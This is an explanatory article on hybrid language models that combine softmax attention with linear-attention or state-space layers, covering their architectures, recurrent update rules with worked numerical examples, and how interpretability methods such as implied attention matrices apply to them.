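# Interpreting hybrid language models that mix attention with linear-attention or state-space layers

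## What is a hybrid language model, and who builds them?

A hybrid language model contains two kinds of layer for carrying information from earlier text to later text. The first is softmax attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which is the design most large language models use. The second is the recurrent layer, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. Recurrent layers include two families with separate histories, linear-attention layers and state-space layers. Engineers combine them with softmax attention mainly to save memory and computation on long texts. The combination complicates interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its output, because the field developed most of its concepts on models that use attention without recurrent layers.

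### Attention, its cache and the fixed-size alternative

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this updated vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it.

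Most of the parameters are in feed-forward networks. These process each position separately, so in a transformer only attention moves information from one position to another. In many recent models, the feed-forward networks are a mixture of experts, meaning that only a few of many sub-networks run for a given token. A name such as "80B-A3B" means that the model has 80 billion parameters in total, about 3 billion of which are active per token.

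An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, every head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. If an earlier token has a weight of 0.9, the output consists mostly of that token's value. The table of weights, with one row per token, is the head's attention pattern.

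The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache. This cache is a large part of why long texts take so many resources to process. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues, gives sizes for a single layer. With 32 key-value heads, 128 numbers per key or value and a text of 32,768 tokens, the cache holds 2 × 32,768 × 32 × 128 numbers, or about 268 million. At two bytes each, that is 512 MiB, and a text twice as long needs twice as much. Models often let several query heads share one key-value head, which reduces the figure to 128 MiB, but the cache still grows in proportion to the text. Computation grows faster than the cache because attention compares every token with every earlier token, so the number of comparisons rises with the square of the length.

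A recurrent layer holds a recurrent state, a vector or matrix of fixed size, rather than an entry for each token. It updates the state at each token and uses it to compute its output. In Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues trained, the state of one recurrent layer consists of 30 matrices of 96 by 192 numbers, about 1 MiB in all, regardless of how many tokens the layer has processed.

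However, a fixed-size state cannot keep an unlimited number of tokens as separate entries. Merrill and colleagues point to earlier work in which purely recurrent models struggled to copy text and recall items from it. This limitation is the usual argument for keeping some attention. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning author who maintains a gallery of model architectures, says that recurrent layers process most of the sequence efficiently, while occasional attention layers give access to individual earlier tokens. This is what designers intend, and experiments are needed to establish what the layers of a trained hybrid actually do.

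### Why interpretability starts from attention patterns

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour through the computations inside it. They study which components matter for a given output, what information those components carry and how they work together. A circuit is a small set of components that together perform a recognisable step.

The best-known example performs induction, which means completing a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains the name "Marta Oliveira" and, some pages later, "Marta" again. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the residual stream, so the position of "Oliveira" now carries the information that "Marta" came before it. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, forms a query at the new "Marta" that matches keys containing this information. It therefore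 attends to "Oliveira" and raises the probability of "Oliveira" as the next token. Researchers have defined other heads in a similar way. A retrieval head, for instance, attends to an item in a long prompt while the model is reproducing that item.

All these definitions start from where the attention weights fall. Attention is the only route between positions in a transformer, and the model computes the weights anyway, so anyone with access to the model can print them. For example, if you give a model the same string of random tokens twice, an induction head shows up as a diagonal stripe in its attention pattern. Researchers can use the pattern to decide where to look first, but it isn't yet an explanation, because a head may put a large weight on a value that hardly affects the output.

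In a hybrid, researchers can start from attention weights for only some of the layers. With three recurrent layers to each attention layer, three quarters of the layers that move information between positions produce no table of weights. The recurrent layers also add information about earlier tokens to the residual stream that later attention heads take as input, so a position that receives attention may contain information about more than its own token.

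### Sequential and parallel layouts

*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) sorts hybrids into inter-layer, or sequential, designs and intra-layer, or parallel, designs. A sequential hybrid alternates the two kinds of layer, so each token's vector passes through a few recurrent layers, then an attention layer, then more recurrent layers. A parallel hybrid runs attention and recurrence side by side within a layer and merges their outputs. Bae and colleagues describe the sequential layout as dominant, partly because it is easy to implement. But in their tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the parallel layout gave the better trade-off between quality and speed.

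Jamba, which the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in March 2024, set the pattern for large sequential hybrids. It has four blocks of eight layers, each with one attention layer and seven layers of Mamba, a state-space design, so only four of its 32 layers are attention layers. In *Jamba* (2024), Lieber, Lenz and colleagues calculate that the model needs a KV cache of 4 GB for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. They chose this ratio of attention to Mamba layers because it needed the least computation among the variants that scored best in small trials. Jamba still did very well at finding a single statement planted in a long text, which they considered noteworthy for a model with four attention layers. A few months later, *Jamba-1.5* (2024) applied the same architecture to a model with 398 billion parameters.

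Since then, hybrids have used from about three recurrent layers per attention layer to seven or more. The table lists the hybrids that matter most for interpretability and Kimi K3, the largest. The counts for the Qwen models and Kimi Linear come from Raschka.

| Model | Developer and year | Recurrent layer | Recurrent to attention layers | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs, 2024 | Mamba | 7:1 (28 and 4) | sequential |
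| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax, 2025 | lightning attention | 7:1 | sequential |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute, 2025 | Mamba family | both within a layer | parallel |
| Nemotron-H | NVIDIA, 2025 | Mamba family | 4 attention layers in the checkpoints studied | sequential |
| Granite 4.0-H | IBM, 2025 | Mamba family | 4 attention layers in the checkpoints studied | sequential |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | Alibaba, 2025 | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 (36 and 12) | sequential |
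| Kimi Linear 48B-A3B | Moonshot AI, 2025 | Kimi Delta Attention | about 3:1 (20 and 7) | sequential |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | Alibaba, 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 (45 and 15) | sequential |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Allen Institute for AI, 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 | sequential |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | 3:1 | sequential |

Mamba, lightning attention, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are all recurrent layers, and differ in how the state changes at each token. Despite its name, lightning attention is a form of linear attention with a fixed-size state. Total layer counts aren't directly comparable across models. Each of Jamba's 32 layers includes a feed-forward network, whereas NVIDIA counts feed-forward layers separately in Nemotron 3 Nano, whose 52 layers are 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 mixture-of-experts layers and 6 attention layers. Nemotron 3 Nano therefore has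 just under four recurrent layers per attention layer. A reader who assumed that all 46 non-attention layers were recurrent would get a ratio of about eight.

Olmo Hybrid is especially useful to researchers because they can compare it with a very similar model, Olmo 3 7B. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3 7B use sliding-window attention, which needs less computation than full attention because it compares each token only with the last few thousand. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept the training as similar as they could. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context ability, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, when both used the same method to handle longer texts.

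Several hybrids also omit the explicit signal of each token's position that most transformers give their attention layers. Lieber and colleagues found that Jamba did not need one, and both Kimi K3 and the released Olmo Hybrid do without it in their finished form. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that the recurrent layers supply this information implicitly, since they process tokens in order. If they are right, the attention layers in these models depend partly on the recurrent layers to locate earlier tokens.

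### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax is the best-documented case of a developer that adopted the hybrid design and later dropped it. *MiniMax-01* (2025) introduced a model with lightning attention in seven of every eight layers. The company chose lightning attention after trials with 1-billion-parameter hybrids, in which it did better overall than two other linear designs. The model's successor, M1, kept the mixture, and MiniMax (2025) presented it as the first large open-weight reasoning model with hybrid attention. M2, which followed, uses full softmax attention in all 62 layers.

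Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the reversal in a blog post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* According to Sun, the earlier hybrid had seemed as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the day, but at larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires the model to chain several facts. The team devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it appeared to match full attention on them, but could not tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Sun also wrote that linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and that software did not yet support it with the usual techniques for serving a model efficiently, such as reusing the cache when prompts share an opening.

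*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, repeats these reasons and adds measurements, but for a different design that mixes full and sliding-window attention and has no recurrent layers. This design scored the same as full attention on two RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it fell from 90 to 72 on one task and from 99 to 93 on the other. MiniMax describes the lightning-attention hybrid's deficits only in words, so outsiders cannot judge how large they were.

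Sun's explanation of the sliding-window failure is relevant to interpretability because it concerns specific attention heads. The team had taken a model trained with full attention and converted it through further training. Sun reports that induction heads and retrieval heads had formed early in the original training, and that the further training could hardly change them. One could identify such heads and keep their full attention, but Sun thought it nearly impossible to find them all. A hybrid trained from the start avoids this problem because it has no heads that formed under another design.

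The Olmo results don't contradict MiniMax's. Olmo 3 uses sliding windows, so the 7-billion-parameter comparison tests Gated DeltaNet against sliding-window attention, not against full attention in every layer. The smaller controlled experiments do include an all-attention model. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the Olmo work, reports in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the 3:1 hybrid with Gated DeltaNet outperformed the standard transformer, while a hybrid with Mamba-2 did worse than the transformer. The kind of recurrent layer therefore matters, and results for lightning attention don't necessarily apply to Gated DeltaNet. Lambert agrees with Sun about software. Because the tools were immature, reinforcement learning took more computation on the 7-billion-parameter hybrid than on its transformer counterpart, although in principle it should have taken less.

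MiniMax again tried to reduce the computation attention needs, this time by using sparse attention in its M3 model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method with the hybrid approach. A light scoring step divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens and picks 16 blocks for each query and group of heads. Ordinary softmax attention then runs over at most those 2,048 tokens. In a test model with 109 billion parameters, this cut attention's computation per token by a factor of 28 at a length of one million tokens, with about the same benchmark results. *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (TechNode, 2026) reported the launch of M4 on 4 December. MiniMax states that all 68 of M4's attention layers use a second version of the mechanism. M3 and M4 are therefore not hybrids in the sense used here. A sparse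 attention head still has a pattern of weights over individual stored tokens, with zeros for the blocks it skips, so the familiar definitions apply to it with little change.

### Who ships hybrids in late 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi team also builds hybrid models. In July 2026 it announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear and by far the largest open-weight model at the time. K3 has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each softmax attention layer, according to a company statement in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*.

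Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution* tallies open models by mechanism. It contains 15 entries that pair linear attention with softmax attention, among them Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, Ant Group's Ling 2.5 to 3.0, Upstage's Solar Open 2 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Seven more have Mamba-like layers, mostly from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, which now extends to 550 billion parameters. These counts overstate the number of independent hybrids, because one of the 15, BTL-3, is an add-on to a Qwen model, and one of the seven, xLSTM 7B, has no attention at all. GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are also listed under sparse attention, so some developers now make a hybrid's remaining attention layers sparse.

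Developers new to hybrid models continue to choose the 3:1 layout. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) describes one such model and compares recurrent layers. In trials on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer layouts of their main GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so no comparable list exists for them. In early 2026, Lambert put the chance that one of the three had recurrent layers at "around a coin flip" and called this a total guess. The companies have a clear economic incentive to use such layers, but Lambert noted that they might have some other efficient design. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss mixes full attention with sliding-window attention, so it is not a recurrent hybrid. It is also not a reliable guide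 to the company's closed models. Outside researchers need a model's weights to switch off a layer or alter a recurrent state, so their experiments use open models.

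## How do the recurrent layers store and read the past?

Most recurrent layers in current hybrids store their state as a matrix and update it at every token. The designs differ mainly in what they do with the old contents when a new item arrives. *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) expresses six of these designs as versions of one equation, with three settings that control how much of the old state fades, how strongly the layer writes the new item, and whether it removes what the state already holds under the same key.

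### Linear attention adds each item to the state

At each token, a head in a linear-attention layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the residual stream, as a softmax head does. It then updates its state S and computes its output o, where t is the position in the text:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The term vₜkₜᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in the value times the j-th number in the key. Multiplying this matrix by a query gives vₜ(kₜ·qₜ), the value times the dot product of key and query. If the key has length one, a query equal to the key returns the value exactly, and a query at right angles to it returns zero. The state is a sum of outer products, so the output is a sum of all the values so far, each weighted by the dot product of its key and the current query. These weights resemble an attention pattern, but without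 a softmax they can be negative and need not add up to one. The layer also stores only the sum of the outer products, not the separate keys and values.

For example, suppose that keys have two numbers and values have one, so the state is a single row of two numbers. The layer writes the value 5 under the key k₁ = (1, 0) and then the value 1 under the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one, but they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The state is (5, 0) after the first write and (5.6, 0.8) after the second. A query equal to k₁ should return 5 but returns 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6, because the overlap adds 0.6 of the second value. A query equal to k₂ should return 1 but returns 0.6 × 5 + 1 = 4.0.

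Now suppose the text gives k₁ a new value of 7. The layer adds it to what is already stored, so reading k₁ returns 12.6. In a real layer the values are vectors, so the result is a mixture of the new value, the old value and part of the value for k₂.

### Lightning attention fades the past at a fixed rate

The usual remedy for this build-up is decay. Before each write, the layer multiplies the old state by a number between zero and one, so older items count for less. In lightning attention that number, λ, is a constant for each head:

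Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The decay is easy to miss in *MiniMax-01*, which prints the recurrence without λ in a derivation that also omits normalisation, activation functions and gating. But it mentions a decay matrix when explaining how to divide a long text between processors, and decay values when describing the software for running the model. *Lightning Attention-2* (2024) gives the algorithm with a constant λ, which multiplies the weight of a token ten positions back by λ¹⁰. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) treats plain linear attention as the special case λ = 1. MiniMax's model code on Hugging Face also passes a decay slope to each lightning layer.

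The exact values in MiniMax-01 are less certain. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (Qin, Shen and Zhong, 2025) gives the formula for TransNormerLLM, an earlier related model: λ = exp(−8j/h × (1 − l/L)), for head j of h in layer l of L. In a model with 64 heads, halfway up the stack, head 1 would retain 54% of an item after ten tokens, while head 64 would retain 2% after a single token. Decay is weaker in later layers. A third-party port of MiniMax's model on Hugging Face also computes the decay slope from the head's number and the layer's depth. If the original does the same, one can calculate how far back each lightning head reaches without running the model on any text.

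The name "lightning" refers to how the software computes this. Updating the state one token at a time while processing a prompt would leave most of the processor idle, so the software splits the text into blocks of 256 tokens. Within a block, it compares queries with keys directly, and it uses the state only to bring in information from earlier blocks. The result is mathematically the same as updating token by token. Similar methods exist for the other matrix-state layers here. These methods compute the state explicitly only at block boundaries, so a researcher who wants to see it after every token may have to run the recurrence separately.

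### In Mamba, decay depends on the token

Mamba-2 has the same update as lightning attention, but computes the decay αₜ afresh at each token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Papers on state-space models use different letters. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) writes the update as mₜ = aₜmₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜᵀ, and the layer reads the state with a vector Cₜ. Here B is the key, x is the value, C is the query, and m is the transpose of S.

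The decay αₜ is a gate, a number that the layer computes from its current input to control how much passes through. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) gives a formula of the kind that Mamba-2 and its successors use. The layer multiplies its input by learned weights, makes the result positive, scales it by a learned constant and takes the exponential of its negative, so αₜ always lies between zero and one. If αₜ stays at 0.99, an item retains 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. If αₜ falls close to zero at one token, perhaps where a new document begins, the layer clears nearly everything it had stored.

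Decay reduces the leakage from old items, but it also weakens the items themselves. With a decay of 0.5 at each step in the example, reading with k₁ after two writes returns 3.1 instead of 5, and reading with k₂ returns 2.5 instead of 1. After the new value of 7 is written for k₁, reading with k₁ returns 8.55. This is closer to 7 than the 12.6 returned without decay, but it still contains some of the old value.

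Mamba-1, the version in Jamba, divides the state more finely. It keeps a separate small state, 16 numbers in the standard configuration, for each channel, meaning each individual number in the vector that passes through the layer. In the same notation, with ⊙ for multiplying matching entries, the update is:

Sₜ = Aₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + (Δₜ ⊙ xₜ)Bₜᵀ

Each row of S is the state of one channel, and all channels share the key Bₜ and the query Cₜ. The gate Δₜ, called the step size, has one value per channel. A large step fades the channel's old contents and writes the new input strongly, while a step near zero leaves the row almost unchanged. Every entry also has its own decay rate in Aₜ, so a channel can hold both recent and older information. Mamba-2 instead has one decay per head, which suits fast matrix multiplication and makes longer keys practical, often of 128 numbers.

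### The delta rule replaces a value

With decay alone, a layer can't remove one outdated item without weakening all the others. DeltaNet removes a specific item through the delta rule, and Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined this rule with Mamba-2's decay to make Gated DeltaNet:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The layer multiplies the old state by αₜ to fade it, then reads what the faded state returns for the new key. It subtracts this reading from the new value, multiplies the difference by the gate βₜ, and writes the result to the state. Gated DeltaNet rescales its queries and keys to length one, so the new value fully replaces the old reading when βₜ is 1. When βₜ is 0, the layer writes nothing.

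In the same example, without decay and with β = 1, the state after the first write is (5, 0). Reading it with k₂ gives 3, but the new value is 1, so the layer writes the difference, −2, under k₂, and the state becomes (3.8, −1.6). Reading with k₂ now gives exactly 1, but reading with k₁ gives 3.8 instead of 5, because the two keys overlap and the correction changed what both return. When the value 7 arrives for k₁, the layer writes the difference, 3.2, under k₁, and reading with k₁ then gives exactly 7.

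| Rule | k₁ after two writes (correct: 5) | k₂ after two writes (correct: 1) | k₁ after the new value (correct: 7) | k₂ after the new value (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5.6 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| Additive, decay 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 8.55 | 5.45 |
| Delta | 3.8 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.92 |
| Delta, decay 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.04 |

The delta rule is exact only for the key it has just written. In the last column, the value read for k₂ has changed from 1 to 2.92, even though the text contained nothing new about k₂, because the two keys overlap and the write to k₁ also changed what was stored for k₂.

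The delta rule can also be viewed as learning while the model reads. Yang and colleagues point out that each update is one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, on the squared difference between the value the state returns for a key and the value it should return. β acts as the learning rate. They also note that letting β go up to 2 lets the layer track changing conditions. With β = 2 and a value of zero, the update reverses the sign of whatever the state holds under the key, so a layer could record whether a switch is on or off.

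Yang and colleagues compared the rules on recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The models had to find one item planted in a longer text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when that text was about 4,000 tokens long.

| Model | Pass-key in repetitive filler | Number in essays | Long random identifier in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule, no decay) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
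| Mamba-2 (decay, no delta rule) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet scores best when the filler is repetitive, because the filler contains little worth storing and decay only does harm. Essays contain a lot that could be stored, so a model that cannot clear its state does badly. This explanation fits the update rules, but Yang and colleagues infer it from the scores and did not test it by altering the states. Even Gated DeltaNet fell to 29.6% on the number task at 8,000 tokens.

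### Variants of these rules

Kimi Delta Attention is Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay for each dimension of the key, so a layer can preserve some directions of the state while others fade.

RWKV is an independent family of recurrent language models. Its state was a vector up to version 4 and has been a matrix since version 5. In version 6, the decay became dependent on the token. RWKV-7 has separate decays, like Kimi Delta Attention, and a removal step, like the delta rule. Unlike the delta rule, it computes the key for removal separately from the key for writing, so a token can delete one item and store another.

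Gated DeltaNet-2 also separates erasing from writing. In Gated DeltaNet, β sets both how much to erase and how much to write. Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced β with one set of gates for erasing and another for writing. They compared their layer with Mamba-3, which keeps the additive rule but writes a combination of the current and previous tokens' items at each step.

| Layer | Update | Decay | Mixing of adjacent tokens | Examples |
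|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | none | none | – |
| Lightning attention | λSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | fixed, one per head | none | MiniMax-01 |
| Mamba-1 | Aₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + (Δₜ ⊙ xₜ)Bₜᵀ | by token, one per entry | short convolution | Jamba |
| Mamba-2 | αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | by token, one per head | short convolution | Nemotron-H, Granite 4.0-H, Falcon-H1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | by token, one per head | short convolution | Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5, Olmo Hybrid |
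| Kimi Delta Attention | Sₜ₋₁diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | by token, one per key channel | short convolution | Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 |
| RWKV-7 | Sₜ₋₁(diag(wₜ) − aₜbₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ | by token, one per key channel | token shift | RWKV-7 models |

In the table, diag(αₜ) is a matrix with the separate decays on its diagonal, and aₜ and bₜ together specify what RWKV-7 removes.

### Short convolutions, token shift and output gates

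In most of these designs, the recurrent layer also has a short convolution that mixes the inputs of adjacent tokens before the state update. Mamba-2's convolution covers the current token and the three before it, with separate learned weights for each channel. Gated DeltaNet passes its queries, keys and values through such convolutions, but computes α and β directly from the current token's residual stream. RWKV uses a simpler method called token shift, which blends each token's input with the previous token's. The code for MiniMax's lightning layers includes neither a short convolution nor token shift.

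As a result, a key can describe the previous tokens as well as its own token, which matters for induction. The convolution also has its own small memory, because the software has to keep the last few inputs until the filter has passed over them. Copying a layer's matrix from one run to another without these inputs copies only part of what the layer carries forward.

After reading the state, Gated DeltaNet and lightning attention normalise the result to a standard size and multiply it by an output gate computed from the current token. The gate can suppress individual channels of the result, so an item can be in the state, and even match the query, while contributing almost nothing to the residual stream.

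### Why a fixed state suffers interference

The errors in the example occur because the keys overlap. If k₂ had been (0, 1), at right angles to k₁, the additive and delta rules would both have returned 5 and 1 exactly. But with two numbers per key, only two keys can be at right angles to each other, and a third must overlap with at least one of them. In general, Yang and colleagues note that the number of items a head can store without interference is at most the number of dimensions in its keys.

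*A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each recurrent layer in Qwen3-Next holds 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, or 2 MB at four bytes per number. Each matrix can hold at most 128 value vectors without overlap, while a long prompt contains many thousands of tokens. Each of the layer's 16 key heads serves two matrices, so the matrices are not addressed independently.

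Interference increases gradually as the state stores more items, with no sharp limit. If keys and values pointed in random directions, n other items in an additive state would add noise of about √(n/128) times the size of the value sought. The noise would be half the size of the value with 32 other items and the same size with 128. A trained model can reduce this noise by giving important items distinct keys and writing unimportant tokens weakly.

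The size of the state is therefore a poor guide to what a layer can retrieve. *MiniMax-01* defines capacity as the size of the recurrent state and concludes that lightning attention has more capacity than softmax attention. This comparison treats softmax attention as a recurrence that restarts at every token, and it leaves out the KV cache that the recurrence rereads. In MiniMax's own trials, models with only lightning attention matched softmax models on most tasks but were worse at finding a statement planted in a long text. The paper attributes this to softmax attention going back over the earlier tokens each time. A larger state did still improve MiniMax's hybrids.

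Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, used very small models trained on artificial tasks to separate a lack of room in the state from a failure to learn what to leave out of it. A gated delta layer with a short convolution and a state of 1,024 numbers could store 32 key-value pairs and answer 98% of questions about them. Yet a two-layer model of the same kind scored 2%, no better than chance, when it had to remember only four pairs across a stretch of distracting tokens. Since the state had ample room, Boesch and Wee concluded that the distractors had overwritten the pairs because the model had not learned what to leave out. When they varied the distance between pairs and question during training, 7 of 10 runs solved the task, compared with 1 of 10 when the distance stayed fixed. Those models processed the text in both directions, but a version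 that processed it only forwards also succeeded in half of its runs. The models are far smaller than any deployed hybrid, but the result suggests that a recurrent layer can fail to recall something even when it has room to store it.

### Why an elementwise state has no direct lookup by key

RecurrentGemma, a hybrid from Google, combines sliding-window attention with recurrent layers whose state is a vector rather than a matrix. In simplified form, the update is hₜ = aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ ⊙ xₜ. Each channel multiplies its own previous value by aₜ, which shrinks it, and adds its new input multiplied by bₜ. Both gates depend on the token.

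RecurrentGemma's state contains no products of keys and values. In an outer-product state, the layer stores the product of every number in the value with every number in the key. Multiplying the state by a later query close to the key then retrieves the whole value, although no part of the state was reserved for that item. This doesn't work in RecurrentGemma, because its state has no key dimension for the query to match. Kale and colleagues therefore say that lookup by key has no direct counterpart there, but they note that the output gate can still select among channels. A model could in principle learn to use its gates to write different kinds of item to different channels and open the right ones later.

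A recurrent layer with an outer-product state can look up information by key, but it doesn't necessarily do so. Kale and colleagues found evidence of such lookups in the late recurrent layers of some Mamba-2 hybrids but not others.

The difference also affects what a researcher should look for in a state. In RecurrentGemma, an individual channel is a natural unit, since each has its own decay. In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, a single entry of the matrix needn't mean anything by itself. Tumma and colleagues show that rotating all of such a head's queries and keys together leaves its outputs exactly the same, even though every number in the state may change. The rotation doesn't change which keys the state responds to or which values it returns. Separate decays for each key channel, as in Kimi Delta Attention, rule out an arbitrary rotation of the stored keys, so the individual key channels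 in those layers are distinct units.

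## Does a recurrent layer have an attention pattern?

A recurrent layer never computes a table of weights over earlier tokens, but researchers can derive one, called the implied attention matrix, from its gates, keys and queries. Each entry is the product of all the factors the layer applies to an item from the token that writes it to the token that reads it. Like a softmax head's attention pattern, the matrix has a row for each reading token and a column for each earlier token, and multiplying it by the values gives exactly what the layer reads from its state. However, its entries behave differently from softmax weights and reveal very little about some computations.

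### Unrolling the recurrence

Mamba-2 is the simpler case. Token s adds vₛkₛᵀ to the state. At each later token, the layer multiplies the whole state by that token's decay, and at token t it multiplies the state by the query qₜ. The output is therefore a weighted sum of all the values so far, in which token s has the weight

wₜₛ = αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ (kₛ·qₜ)

In the notation of the Mamba papers, this is the same product of decays times Cₜ·Bₛ. Lightning attention has a constant decay, so the product of decays is λᵗ⁻ˢ.

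Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a matrix at each token r, not by a single number. The matrix is Mᵣ = αᵣ(I − βᵣkᵣkᵣᵀ), which fades the state and removes some of what it holds under the new key. The weight of token s at token t becomes

wₜₛ = βₛ kₛᵀ Mₛ₊₁ ⋯ Mₜ qₜ

Every token between s and t contributes a matrix to this product, so each of them can change the weight.

The earlier example with overlapping keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) shows the effect. The layer writes 5 under k₁, then 1 under k₂, then 7 under k₁, with β = 1 and no decay. After the first two writes, a query equal to k₁ gives the second token a weight of k₂·k₁ = 0.6. The first token's weight would have been 1, but the second write reduced it to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The table gives the weights for both queries.

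| Query | Read after | Weight of 5 (under k₁) | Weight of 1 (under k₂) | Weight of 7 (under k₁) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | two writes | 0.64 | 0.6 | – | 3.8 |
| k₂ | two writes | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| k₁ | three writes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| k₂ | three writes | −0.384 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 2.92 |

The outputs match those of the recurrence. For instance, the last row gives −0.384 × 5 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 2.92.

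### How the weights differ from softmax weights

As in plain linear attention, the weights in a row can be negative and need not add up to one. The rows in the table add up to 1.24, 1, 1 and 0.856, and in the last row the value 5 gets a negative weight even though its key has a positive dot product with the query. By contrast, a softmax head comparing k₁ with the first two keys would turn the dot products 1 and 0.6 into weights of about 0.6 and 0.4. Gated DeltaNet normalises the result after reading the state, so only the proportions between a row's weights matter, not their overall size.

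In a softmax head, other tokens affect a token's weight only through the normalisation, which scales the whole row by the same factor. The decay in Mamba-2 also scales the weights of all earlier tokens by the same factor. In Gated DeltaNet, a later token's effect depends on both the stored item and the query. The second write reduces the first token's weight to zero for the query k₂, but only to 0.64 for the query k₁. A low weight may therefore mean that the query and key don't match, or that they match but a later token has overwritten the item. To tell these apart, a researcher has to look at the individual factors.

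### Attention maps for Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025; preprint 2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the matrix for Mamba-1 and used it to explain the model's outputs. Because Mamba-1 has a separate decay for every entry of its state, each channel has its own matrix, which is the sum of one matrix per state entry. A layer therefore has far more of these matrices than a transformer layer has heads. In a small image model, they counted 384 channels, before splitting them into state entries, compared with 3 attention heads in a similar transformer. The number of entries in each matrix also grows with the square of the text's length, so computing them all loses the efficiency that motivated the recurrent layer.

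Ali and colleagues compared maps from a 130-million-parameter Mamba with those of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. The maps looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens became more visible in deeper layers. However, Ali and colleagues took absolute values of the Mamba weights and rescaled them before drawing the maps. This hides negative weights, one of the main differences from softmax attention.

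They also tested whether the maps identified the tokens that mattered. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they ranked tokens by relevance and measured how the model's output changed as they used more of them. A Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.915, and a Pythia model of similar size scored 0.909 with an established method for transformers. Ali and colleagues caution against comparing methods across architectures. Their relevance scores also combined the matrices with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, so the result doesn't show how informative the matrices are alone.

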